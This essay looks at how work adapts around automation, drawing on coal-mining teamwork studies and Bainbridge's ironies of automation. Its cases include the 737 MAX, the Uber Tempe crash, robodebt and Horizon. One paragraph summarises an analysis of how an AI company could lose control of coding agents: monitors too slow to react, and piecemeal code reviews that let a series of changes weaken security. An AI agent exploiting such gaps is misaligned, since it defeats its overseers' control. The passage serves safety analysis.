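After the Second World War, Britain's nationalised coal industry was mechanising, but productivity wasn't keeping pace. Miners were leaving for factory jobs, and those who stayed missed about one shift in five. Eric Trist, a social scientist, and Ken Bamforth, a former miner, worked at the Tavistock Institute in London. In 1951 they published a paper on what the "longwall" method of mining had done to the miners.

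Under the older "hand-got" methods, a small team dug a short stretch of coal and did every task itself. With machinery, a much larger group could work one very long coal face over three shifts, each man doing a single job. Talking About Organizations' *Sociotechnical Systems* explains that no team or worker could see the whole task. Managers couldn't either, so they added layers of supervision. Trist and Bamforth reported poor morale, infighting and blame.

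Trist and Bamforth relied on observation and interviews, and their 1951 paper left out their best comparison. At his old colliery, Bamforth had found miners working a newly opened seam, the Haighmoor, with modern equipment. They had gone back to self-managing groups that swapped jobs and shifts. Absence was low and productivity was high. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, recalls that the regional coal board stopped the research and objected to any mention of the seam. The board thought such groups could never run a longwall.

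### The same machines with two kinds of team

Tavistock researchers later found miners in Durham doing that. In *Alternative Work Organizations*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues compared two longwall faces at neighbouring pits, in the same seam and with the same cutting machines. Each day, the miners on both faces undercut the coal, blasted it loose, shovelled it onto a conveyor, and then moved the equipment forward.

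On the "conventional" face, 38 men worked in 14 groups, and the pit paid each group for its own task. On the "composite" face, 41 men worked as a single team, shared their pay equally and organised their own job rotation. If they finished a task early, they started the next one.

The conventional groups made work for each other. Cutters, who were paid by the yard, left some coal behind for the fillers to dig out. Fillers, who were paid by the ton, gave little thought to how their roof supports would affect the men who moved the conveyor. The face workers spent 32% of their time on work outside the main tasks. Of this, 7 percentage points were unavoidable, and the other 25 came from work that one group created for another. Nobody complained, because the pit paid for the extra work too.

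| | Conventional | Composite |
|---|---|---|
| Cycles behind schedule after the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Weeks without losing a day's cut | 12 | 65 |
| Shifts missed, all reasons | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Shifts missed because of accidents | 6.8% | 3.2% |
| Shifts missed for no stated reason | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| Tons per man per shift | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| Share of the face's estimated potential output | 78% | 95% |

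The tonnage figures exaggerate the difference, because the composite face had 26 inches of coal to dig, compared with 21 at the conventional face, and better haulage. Adjusted for both, the composite team's advantage was about 22% (last row). Trist later put it at 25% and overstated how similar the two faces were, describing them as alike in everything except how the men organised the work.

Pay also differed, with up to 42% of a composite miner's possible earnings depending on the whole team's output, so the bonus may explain part of the result. The conventional face resembles the situation Holmstrom and Milgrom later modelled, in which workers neglect tasks that don't count towards their pay. Trist and colleagues also acknowledge that they compared only one face of each kind, and that the best conventional faces probably outperformed the worst composite ones.

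They next compared two composite teams that worked side by side in the same pit, with the same equipment and pay agreement. The men in one team mostly kept to one job and one place, while those in the other moved around freely. The second team consistently extracted 2 to 3 percentage points more of the available coal and missed 8% of shifts, compared with 10% for the first. When the seam deteriorated and the work became heavier, absences rose in the first team but not in the second. These differences are much smaller than those between the conventional and composite faces, though the two teams were also much more alike.

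The results are good evidence against Taylor's belief that a manager should fix each worker's task in advance, but they are little evidence about replacing workers altogether, because no machine replaced anyone in either comparison. They also complicate the idea of marginalised judgement. Front-line supervisors on the conventional face spent much of their time bargaining over a price list with 170 items, while the list for the composite face had seven. When the miners began to manage themselves, one of three shift managers became unnecessary, and some supervisors felt that their jobs had disappeared.

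### Principles that didn't spread

The Tavistock researchers concluded that an organisation should choose its equipment and its way of organising work at the same time, which they called joint optimisation. For example, suppose machine X produces 80 units a day with fixed roles and 85 with shared roles, while machine Y produces 75 with fixed roles and 95 with shared roles. An engineer who takes fixed roles for granted will buy X. The managers then can't get more than 85 units a day, however well they organise the staff.

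Albert Cherns turned the approach into a list of design principles in 1976. One, minimal critical specification, is that a designer should specify only what is essential and let the people doing the work decide how to do it. Another, according to Psych Safety's *The Principles of Sociotechnical Design*, is that whoever first meets a problem should deal with it as close as possible to its source instead of passing it up the hierarchy. On the composite face, this meant setting a roof support properly in the first place. The conventional fillers were just as close to the problem and just as free to prevent it, but they lacked a reason to care, so discretion was not enough without shared responsibility.

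Trist added that a team whose members each have several skills can respond in far more ways than one whose members have one skill each. By the law of requisite variety, this helps only if the team's problems need different responses. Problems underground often did, because roofs, faults and conveyor breakdowns varied from day to day.

Composite working did not spread widely, despite its better results in the Durham studies. The National Coal Board accepted those results but was busy closing uneconomic pits and negotiating a national agreement with the union, and did nothing to encourage it. Guest, Knox and Warhurst (2022), in *Humanizing work in the digital age*, describe similar disappointments elsewhere. Four Indian weaving mills adopted group working in the 1950s and improved both output and quality. By 1970 group working was intact in one mill, had deteriorated in two and had disappeared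 from the fourth. In an American coal mine, an experiment with self-managing groups went well, but the workforce narrowly voted against extending it.

One explanation is that managers valued control more than output. The leader of the textile union in Ahmedabad told Trist that other mill owners did not want to share power. This would be another exception to the premise that optimisers choose whatever scores best, like the one in David Noble's history of machine tools, except that here the managers rejected the arrangement that relied more on workers' judgement.

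The other explanation is that the gains were less solid than they looked. Guest and colleagues report that critics found much of the research lacking in rigour, and that improvements often faded once the researchers left. They also cite a review of 134 American experiments, of which only 16% changed the technology, so most attempts at joint optimisation had changed only the social side. The published cases can't show which explanation matters more, partly because the people who reported the successes had usually helped bring them about.

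### Work as imagined and work as done

The coal board managers' picture of longwall mining left out a quarter of the time men spent at the face. Hollnagel and Dekker describe this kind of gap between work-as-imagined and work-as-done, and they think new technology can widen such gaps.

Their main example is a 1996 study by Richard Cook and David Woods of anaesthetists and technicians in heart surgery. A hospital had introduced a new computerised system for monitoring patients. During an operation with a heart-lung machine, the team needs to see rapid changes in blood pressure, but the system didn't show them in a usable form when it started up. Before each operation, technicians therefore had to:

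1. plug in the cables from the pressure sensors
2. label each channel, so that everyone knew which sensor it belonged to
3. set the sensors to zero, both mechanically and electronically
4. assign the channels to a window with a fixed scale
5. bring that window up on the screen

The staff came to call the result the "normal" screen, although somebody had to rebuild it every time. A manager who looked in during surgery would have seen a monitoring system that worked well, and the designers might never have learned how much effort the rebuilding took.

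This is persuasive evidence that the system depended on people to adapt it, but weaker evidence that such systems always will, since a software update that opened the right window automatically would have made most of the routine unnecessary. Hollnagel and Dekker are probably right that some gap will always remain, but that doesn't establish how large it will be or who is best placed to deal with it.

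Hollnagel and Dekker want managers to find out why people work as they do, and then keep the variation within "acceptable limits" rather than simply enforce compliance. Like Kahneman, they want to keep useful differences and reduce harmful ones, so they are closer to him than their language suggests. However, they offer little guidance on the hardest part, which is deciding where the limits should be.

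### Ten million arrivals

Observers can watch only a few workplaces, but electronic records cover almost everything an aircraft does. NASA researchers used such records to compare more than 10 million US flights with the published arrival profiles, which specify the route, heights and speeds an aircraft should follow as it approaches an airport. Only 12.4% of the flights complied fully.

NASA cautioned that the reasons for this apparently large gap between imagined and actual work were unknown. A pilot might have adjusted the descent to suit the wind, or a controller might have sent the aircraft on a shortcut because the sky was clear. Some pilots may have flown imprecisely. The profile may be badly designed, or the analysts may have counted a trivial difference as a departure from it. Holbrook and colleagues concluded from their own work that flight data can show what a crew did, but that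 researchers have to ask people to find out why.

They also argue that flights go well because people vary their performance and make sensible adjustments, not because they follow procedures. This doesn't follow from the compliance figure. If 87.6% of all flights depart from the profile, about 87.6% of safe flights will too, even if the departures make no difference. To test whether departures help, researchers would need to compare how often something goes wrong on flights that comply and on flights that don't, in similar weather and traffic. Even then, crews may depart from the profile because the situation is already difficult, which would make the departures look more dangerous than they are.

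### Following the rules exactly

In a work-to-rule, staff in a dispute with their employer turn up as usual but follow every written instruction to the letter. The disruption this causes shows that the instructions don't fully describe the job.

In July 1968 PATCO, a new union for American air traffic controllers, told its members to keep aircraft exactly as far apart as the official manual required. Controllers at busy airports had routinely let aircraft fly closer together to handle the traffic. The campaign caused long delays, especially around New York. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott describes a later case at Caterpillar, which makes heavy machinery. Its workers returned to the procedures the company's engineers had written and gave up the quicker methods they had developed on the job.

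In both cases the organisation's normal output had depended on people not following its rules. These cases are stronger evidence than observations of people adapting, because they show what happens when people stop. But they aren't clean experiments, because staff in a dispute want to cause disruption. They may choose the slowest reading of an ambiguous rule, or stop doing favours that no rule mentions.

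The rule-breaking also contributed different things. At Caterpillar it seems to have contributed know-how, which an engineer could in principle have written down and given to a machine. The controllers' departures from the manual increased capacity but may have reduced safety. The union called its campaign Operation Air Safety, which implied that the normal way of working was dangerous. Passengers had been getting shorter delays and smaller safety margins without knowing it, and the lack of collisions on an ordinary day could not show whether the trade-off was worthwhile.

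### Adaptations that do harm

A study of hospital medicines shows how one adaptation can be both useful and dangerous. Many hospitals print a bar code on each patient's wristband and another on each medicine. The nurse scans both, and a computer checks that they match. Ross Koppel and colleagues (2008) watched nurses use these systems and found 15 kinds of workaround, with 31 causes. The causes included torn labels, flat batteries and wristbands that patients had soaked or chewed. Nurses overrode the system's alerts for 10.3% of the medicines they recorded.

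As a workaround, some nurses kept spare copies of patients' bar codes and scanned those instead of the wristbands. This let them give medicine when a wristband was unreadable, but the scan no longer confirmed that they had the right patient. The nurses had good reasons, and the workaround would usually have caused no harm. A researcher who watched only successful shifts might well have recorded it as skilled adaptation.

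Rare harm is hard to rule out by observation. If a researcher watches 500 adaptations and none causes harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 0.6%, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing no harm in 500 cases. In a hospital where staff make 100,000 adaptations a year, up to 600 could be harmful. Staff face the same problem when they try to learn from their own experience.

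In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for the way engineers and managers came to accept damage to the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets. The design was supposed to keep hot gas away from the seals, but engineers found erosion after the second flight, in 1981. They analysed it, decided there was enough safety margin, and kept flying. Each safe return made similar damage seem more acceptable, until a seal failed in January 1986 and seven astronauts died.

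Challenger's last launch followed 24 successful shuttle flights. Those successes were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed, because a vehicle with a 1 in 25 chance of disaster on each flight would have about a 38% chance of completing 24 flights without one.

Vaughan expected to find rule-breaking at NASA, but she found that the managers had mostly followed the rules, including those for reviewing and accepting risks, while the standard itself had changed. People often use her phrase differently, to mean that staff got into the habit of breaking rules, as in Brandwine's example of the nurse who stops answering alarms. The NASA case is a warning about gradual adaptation, but it doesn't support making people comply more strictly with procedures.

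### The dispute over Safety-II

Hollnagel bases a general theory of safety on the value of adaptation. He calls the traditional approach Safety-I, which defines safety as having few accidents and looks for the causes of what goes wrong. His alternative, Safety-II, defines safety as having as many things as possible go right, and studies how people manage this in everyday work. Holbrook and colleagues used Safety-II to look for successes in flight records.

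Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, rejects both the history and the remedy in *Safety III* (2020). Leveson argues that Safety-I is a caricature, because engineers in aviation and defence have spent decades identifying hazards before a system goes into service. Leveson also argues that good results are a poor guide to safety, since a plant can meet its production targets every day while moving closer to an explosion. Leveson objects to relying on front-line staff to make up for bad design, and wants engineers to control the hazards and design the system so that people can respond flexibly when they need to.

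Leveson's second point is the most damaging to Safety-II, and both the bar codes and the shuttle seals illustrate it. An observer who doesn't know which hazards matter can't tell a useful adaptation from one that removes a safeguard. But the hazard analyst also needs Hollnagel's kind of evidence, because nobody designing the bar-code system would have listed chewed wristbands as a hazard without having spent time on a ward.

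*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches to examine how an AI company might lose control of coding agents that can change the company's own software. It uses a method Hollnagel developed for studying how ordinary variations in work combine, and methods from Leveson's tradition for finding missing or late controls.

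Leveson's method identified controls that could work in theory but act too late, such as a monitor that takes 30 minutes to react to an agent that works much faster. Hollnagel's method instead showed how routine variation could gradually weaken safeguards without any single control failing. Carlucci and colleagues also note that code reviewers look at one change at a time, so they may approve a long series of reasonable changes that together loosen the company's security. This resembles the drift Vaughan described, but Carlucci and colleagues analysed a hypothetical company using public documents, so their analysis shows how such drift could happen, not how often it does.

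### Checking and repairing what AI produces

There is still little field evidence on the repair work that AI creates, but the research organisation METR recorded some of this work directly in a 2025 experiment. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task and recorded their screens.

The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and spent about 9% of their time on the AI tasks reviewing and cleaning up its output. They also spent time writing prompts and waiting. They took 19% longer with AI than without it. Coding agents have improved a lot since then, so these figures are a poor guide to how much repair the output of today's tools needs.

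After finishing, the programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. If people can be this wrong about their own work, interviews alone are weak evidence of how much an adaptation helps. This applies to the Haighmoor miners and NASA's pilots too.

In a much larger study, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) summarises the results. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues an hour on average. Those with two months' experience did about as well as unaided agents with more than six. The most skilled became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

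Liu and colleagues think the assistant spread good practice around the team. If so, it did roughly what Taylor wanted managers to do, collecting the best workers' methods and passing them on to everybody else. Much of the variation between agents was evidently not worth keeping, since novices did better without it. The small decline among the best agents suggests that some of their variation was valuable. But the study measured output and quality, not how often agents corrected the assistant, so it can't show how much of the 15% depended on those corrections.

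### When the machine improves

Watching people compensate for one machine can't show whether they would have to compensate for a better one. Coal mining offers some evidence, because longwall equipment kept changing after the Tavistock researchers left. Allsop and Wray found in *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working* that British miners' groups kept much of their autonomy through new machines and new pay systems. They lost it when managers introduced what Allsop and Wray call full automation, which included surveillance that made the work visible from outside. This suggests that the groups' autonomy had depended partly on managers being unable to see their work.

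The automation can't have been complete by today's standards. North American Mining's *Unfolding longwall automation* (2025) reports that harsh conditions underground long prevented a fully reliable system, and that the first automatic and semi-automatic longwalls appeared only in the past decade. The variable, unpredictable conditions that made the miners' flexibility valuable also delayed automation.

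Machines can now do some of the work that distinguished the Durham teams. The composite team was good at keeping the face straight, one of the tasks that the conventional groups neglected. In *LASC Longwall Automation*, the Australian research agency CSIRO describes a system it has developed that continuously steers the cutting equipment and tracks its position in three dimensions. Earlier systems required the mine to stop production for this. The new one raises productivity. It also keeps people away from the most dangerous part of the mine, which better teamwork at the face could not do.

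## Accident investigations and public inquiries into automated systems

When a machine takes over most of a job, someone usually stays on to handle whatever it can't. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that this arrangement tends to undermine itself. She wrote about chemical plants and flight decks, but her argument applies to any machine that needs a person in reserve. She also made fairly specific claims about what would go wrong, so official reports on later failures offer a way to test her argument.

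### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge began with a designer who considers the operator unreliable and inefficient and tries to eliminate them. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Designers make mistakes too, and removing the operator does not remove those.
2. The designer automates whatever is easy to specify and leaves the operator the rest, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks.
3. The operator's skills fade because they rarely use them.
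4. The operator no longer has a feel for what the process is doing at any given moment.
5. The operator has to watch a machine that the company installed because it does the job better than a person.

The claim about fading skills concerns both manual skill and memory. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level in a few smooth steps, but after months of only watching may overshoot and have to correct, as a novice does. Operators also take over only when something is already wrong, when they need more skill than usual and fewer other tasks. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time depended on people who had learned to run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have that knowledge.

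Operators who controlled a plant by hand often arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who takes over in an emergency has no such time to prepare.

Bainbridge cited Mackworth's vigilance experiments and concluded that monitoring has to be left to an alarm. But someone then has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. The machine may also compensate for a developing fault, hiding the fault until it is out of control. Bainbridge called it an impossible task for a person to check a computer's decisions as it makes them if the computer uses more information, more quickly, than a person can.

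The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) applies the argument to AI. On a test of doctoral-level science questions, human experts score about 65% and the leading model about 94%. The paper argues that reviewers who do less of the work themselves understand it less well and catch fewer mistakes. That is plausible, but the test scores don't measure how well people spot a model's errors.

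Bainbridge wanted machines to stop a process automatically where stopping it is cheap. Where a failure would unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, and thought nobody should build the plant if engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. For slower failures, operators could keep in practice by running the process by hand for part of each shift, or by using a simulator. The most successful automated systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

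Bainbridge explains how automation can cause new failures, but not whether there will be more failures overall. In terms of the earlier model of a person watching a machine, she claims that the person catches a smaller share of the machine's errors as the machine improves. The table excludes any errors the person introduces.

| Machine fails | Person catches | Failures that get through |
|---|---|---|
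| 1 run in 100 | 80% | 0.20% |
| 1 run in 200 | 20% | 0.40% |
| 1 run in 1,000 | 20% | 0.08% |

Halving the machine's failure rate makes things worse here, because the person then catches a much smaller share of the failures. If the failure rate falls to a tenth, the person's loss of skill no longer matters much.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed shortly after take-off, killing 157. On both flights a faulty sensor triggered software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

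Boeing had given the MAX larger engines, which tended to push its nose up in some conditions, and added MCAS to counteract this. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), from the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes roughly how it worked:

1. A sensor measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle was too high while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down. On the accident flights the first such movement lasted nine or ten seconds.
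2. The pilot could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel.
3. If the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

To stop the cycle, the pilots had to use two other switches to cut the electric power to that part of the tail. MCAS acted on the reading from only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, reports that in March 2016 Boeing asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, to remove MCAS from the crew manual, and the FAA agreed. One of Boeing's main goals was for pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. Most crews first learned that MCAS existed from a message Boeing sent to airlines 12 days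 after the Lion Air crash.

Boeing's safety analysis relied on pilots to recognise an MCAS failure and respond immediately, an assumption that FAA guidance allowed. Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the tail and leaving everything else normal. But on the accident flights, the NTSB found, the faulty sensor that triggered MCAS also made the control column shake to warn of a stall, and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing had tested none of these warnings together with the tail movement. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, said that crews "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed they would", according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

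The engineers did trust the pilots. Their mistake was to assume the pilots would reliably respond within seconds, without telling them what they might have to respond to.

Three crews faced the fault, and each responded differently.

| Flight | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, 28 October 2018 | A third pilot, travelling as a passenger in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the crew to cut the power | Landed safely |
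| Lion Air, 29 October 2018 | The crew countered MCAS more than 20 times with the control-wheel switches | Crashed |
| Ethiopian Airlines, 10 March 2019 | The crew apparently cut the power while the nose was still set too low, then restored it, and MCAS activated again | Crashed |

The first flight is good evidence that people can rescue a system from a fault its designers did not foresee. The rescue depended on someone with no flying duties, which fits Bainbridge's point that a person who takes over should have less to do than usual. But the rescue also hid the danger, because the captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but not that the crew had cut the power, so the next day's pilots did not know what had saved the aircraft.

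After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA told pilots to use an existing procedure for a tail that moves on its own, but at first neither mentioned MCAS. The FAA later said it had left out the name because it was not in the manuals and might have confused crews in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, disagreed. She told Congress that the signs of an MCAS failure differed significantly from those the procedure described, which slowed diagnosis. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that, even after the second crash, Boeing and the FAA overemphasised the pilots' role and played down the design.

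The pilots and mechanics did make mistakes. Indonesia's final report lists nine contributing factors. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) summarises the report as concluding that Boeing was the catalyst but that the crash would not have happened without the other factors. According to AVweb's *Lion Air* (2019), the nine included poor cockpit teamwork, gaps in training and a miscalibrated sensor that maintenance staff had not detected.

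The 737 MAX crashes support Bainbridge's claims that designers' errors cause problems and that automation leaves people with the hardest tasks. They don't support her claim that skills fade without use, because the pilots had not forgotten how MCAS worked. The crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009 is a more direct test of that claim. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew stalled an aircraft they could have kept flying. French investigators found that the two pilots at the controls had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude. Even in this case, it is hard to tell whether the pilots had lost the skill or never had it.

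### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver behind the wheel. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did.

| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
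|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "other" and "vehicle" |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, and soon predicted that it would continue along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Switched to "other" and planned to steer around a stationary object |
| 1.2 | Recognised a bicycle in the car's path, too late to steer around it |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and began a plan to slow down gradually |

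The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been. It therefore kept treating her as a new object, often a stationary one, as she walked steadily across the road.

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software began a one-second pause during which it would not brake. Uber had added the pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent a collision. Otherwise it would slow down gradually, even though hard braking would have made the impact less severe. Uber relied on the safety driver to handle such emergencies, but the software gave no warning until 0.2 seconds before impact.

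Uber had also disabled the car's built-in Volvo automatic emergency braking. Streetsblog USA reports that Uber considered it incompatible with its own system at the time. Cheek uses automatic emergency braking as the model case for taking people out of the loop. The Tempe crash is therefore partly a case of disabling a machine that might have helped.

The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down for much of the approach and looked up about a second before impact. Fortune (2019) reports that she had been watching a video on a mobile device. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force, and named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It described such prolonged distraction as typical of automation complacency, which Parasuraman and his colleagues had measured in the laboratory. But Vasquez had put the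 phone by the console before setting off, so her distraction can't be explained simply by attention drifting after a long, uneventful drive.

Uber had made the driver's job harder. Its procedures required the driver to watch the road, keep hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and report unusual events on a tablet. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. It had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing factors, along with Arizona's lax oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly while impaired by drugs.

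Prosecutors took a narrower view and charged only Vasquez. In 2019 a county attorney found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years' probation.

Uber later changed both the operators' working conditions and the software. It put two people in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. It also removed the pause before emergency braking and reported no increase in hard braking from false alarms. When Uber reran the crash in a simulation with newer software, the car recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber was testing its own product, but the result suggests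 that better software, as well as a better supervisor, could have saved her.

### Australia's robodebt scheme

The robodebt scheme was much simpler than a self-driving car, and nobody needed to take over from it within seconds. Its central rule spread people's annual income from tax records evenly over the year and compared the result with the income they had reported to the welfare agency.

Suppose someone earns AU$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The annual total of AU$26,000 averages AU$1,000 a fortnight, so the program assumes the person was earning that much while on benefits. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned, the program calculates a false debt of AU$500 for each of 13 fortnights, or AU$6,500.

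Averaging is accurate for someone whose income never changes. But people who claim benefits for part of a year often do so because their income has changed, so the rule was least accurate for many of the people it was most likely to flag.

According to MIT Sloan Management Review, officials used to investigate the 20,000 most extreme discrepancies between the two sets of records and look for other evidence before they contacted anyone. From 2015 the government automated the process and treated every discrepancy as an overpayment. Recipients had to prove otherwise, sometimes with records from seven years earlier, and the system automatically referred anyone who did not reply to a debt collector. By 2019 the scheme had identified an estimated 734,000 overpayments worth AU$2 billion. The government later agreed to refund 470,000 debts. Some of the people refunded may have been overpaid, but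 averaging could not prove it.

A parliamentary committee received evidence of at least two suicides linked to the scheme. In 2023 a Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Officials had received legal advice in 2014 that averaging did not comply with social security law, but the government went ahead. In a sealed chapter of the report, Holmes referred several people for possible civil or criminal action.

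The commission also heard from Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who had warned the head of her department in 2017 that the scheme was raising false debts. Her judgement was sound, but she had no authority to stop the letters.

This case only partly fits Bainbridge's argument. The designers could not automate the difficult task of finding out what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. They left it to the recipients rather than to an operator, and many recipients had little money and no legal help. The program also did exactly what officials wanted, so the main fault was their decision to use an unlawful rule, not a technical mistake.

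### The Post Office and Horizon

In 1999 the British Post Office began to introduce Horizon, accounting software made by the company now called Fujitsu. Most branches belonged to sub-postmasters, self-employed managers whom the Post Office held responsible for missing money. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded that they pay it, and it prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting. Courts across the United Kingdom convicted about 1,000 people based on Horizon data. In 2025 the first volume of a public inquiry's report found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

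Many of the shortfalls in Horizon's records did not exist. One fault was discovered in 2015 at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland. When the screen froze while staff were recording a delivery of cash, each extra press of the enter key recorded the delivery again. The branch appeared to be missing £24,000. Fujitsu's staff could also change a branch's accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years. In 2019 a High Court judge, Peter Fraser, ruled that the original version of Horizon had not been "remotely robust".

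Sub-postmasters found this very hard to prove in court. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament abolished this requirement on the advice of the Law Commission, which had argued that most computer errors are either obvious at once or come from mistakes in the data people enter. Courts then presumed that a computer was working unless there was evidence to the contrary. The Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence in their records.

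The old requirement was burdensome for routine records, and a witness who sincerely but wrongly believed that Horizon was working could have satisfied it. But its repeal was based on the premise that people are the least reliable part of a system, and made that premise a rule of evidence. This reasoning did not account for faults that look exactly like human mistakes or theft, such as the one at Dalmellington.

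A computer can also be very reliable and still lead to many false accusations. Suppose a system wrongly shows a shortfall in one of every 10,000 weekly branch accounts. With 12,000 branches, this happens about 62 times a year. If 62 sub-postmasters also steal money each year, and their thefts show up in the same way, half of the people with unexplained shortfalls are innocent. A court that knows only that the software is right 99.99% of the time could easily conclude that they are all guilty.

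In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, finding that the Post Office had failed to investigate or disclose problems with Horizon. Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in 2024. The Ministry of Justice did not ask for evidence on whether to change the presumption that computers work correctly until January 2025. It suggested treating software-generated evidence, such as Horizon's, differently from routine digital material such as text messages and breathalyser readings. This would avoid a return to proving that every device works, but lawyers would have to decide which evidence belongs in each category.

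### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, while the person blamed for the failure protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

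The idea combines a claim about blame with a claim about control, and the second is harder to establish.

| Case | Who took the blame at first | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | The pilots | Cut the power, if they identified the problem quickly enough |
| Tempe | The safety driver | Watched the road and braked |
| Robodebt | Benefit recipients | Found old payslips and appealed |
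| Horizon | Sub-postmasters | Very little without access to the underlying records |

Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, fits best, although the sub-postmasters were not supervising an automated decision in the usual sense. Some signed accounts they knew to be wrong, often because they had to declare a balance before they could open the next day. That was an individual act, but it hid a reported loss that many of them could not explain and that may have been a software error.

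The MAX pilots fit the idea of a crumple zone fairly well. They had some control, as the first Lion Air crew showed, but Boeing had withheld information that would have made that control easier to use. Prosecutors later charged one individual, Boeing's former chief technical pilot Mark Forkner, with deceiving the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted him in 2022. His lawyers called him a scapegoat, so people inside a company may also end up in the crumple zone.

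Vasquez is the most difficult case because she probably could have prevented the death, and it is reasonable to hold a safety driver responsible for looking at a screen instead of the road. Her case still fits Elish's description because the criminal case ended with her, although Uber had designed the pause, disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking and removed the second person from the car.

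Robodebt fits this pattern least well, because the welfare recipients were not operating the system. The Royal Commission also placed much of the blame on senior officials and ministers, though only after years of complaints.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw on research into disasters such as Chernobyl and Challenger in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They argue that accidents can happen even when every component works as designed, so investigators should look at the whole organisation and generally assume that operators were doing their best. This is a sensible starting point and suits the 737 MAX, where business pressure shaped both the training and the safety analysis. But investigators must be willing to drop the assumption. It is hard to describe people as acting in good faith when they withhold evidence from a defendant or continue a scheme after lawyers have advised that it is illegal.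 In both inquiries, the worst individual conduct came from people far removed from operating the system.

### Why inquiries can't show the average effect

Public inquiries examine systems that have failed, so the four cases show what can go wrong, but not how often it does or whether the same work went wrong more often before automation. Statistics on human error have a similar fault, because they count people's failures but not their successes.

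For example, suppose drivers cause 100 deaths a year, and automation prevents 90 of these but causes ten others. Investigators would blame automation for half of the remaining 20 deaths, although the total had fallen by 80%. Shortly after its Tempe investigation, the NTSB told a Senate committee that 36,560 people had died on American roads in 2018, and linked the large majority of those deaths to human error. The claim about human error has the problems described earlier, but the total shows how many deaths fall outside an investigation of one test-car crash.

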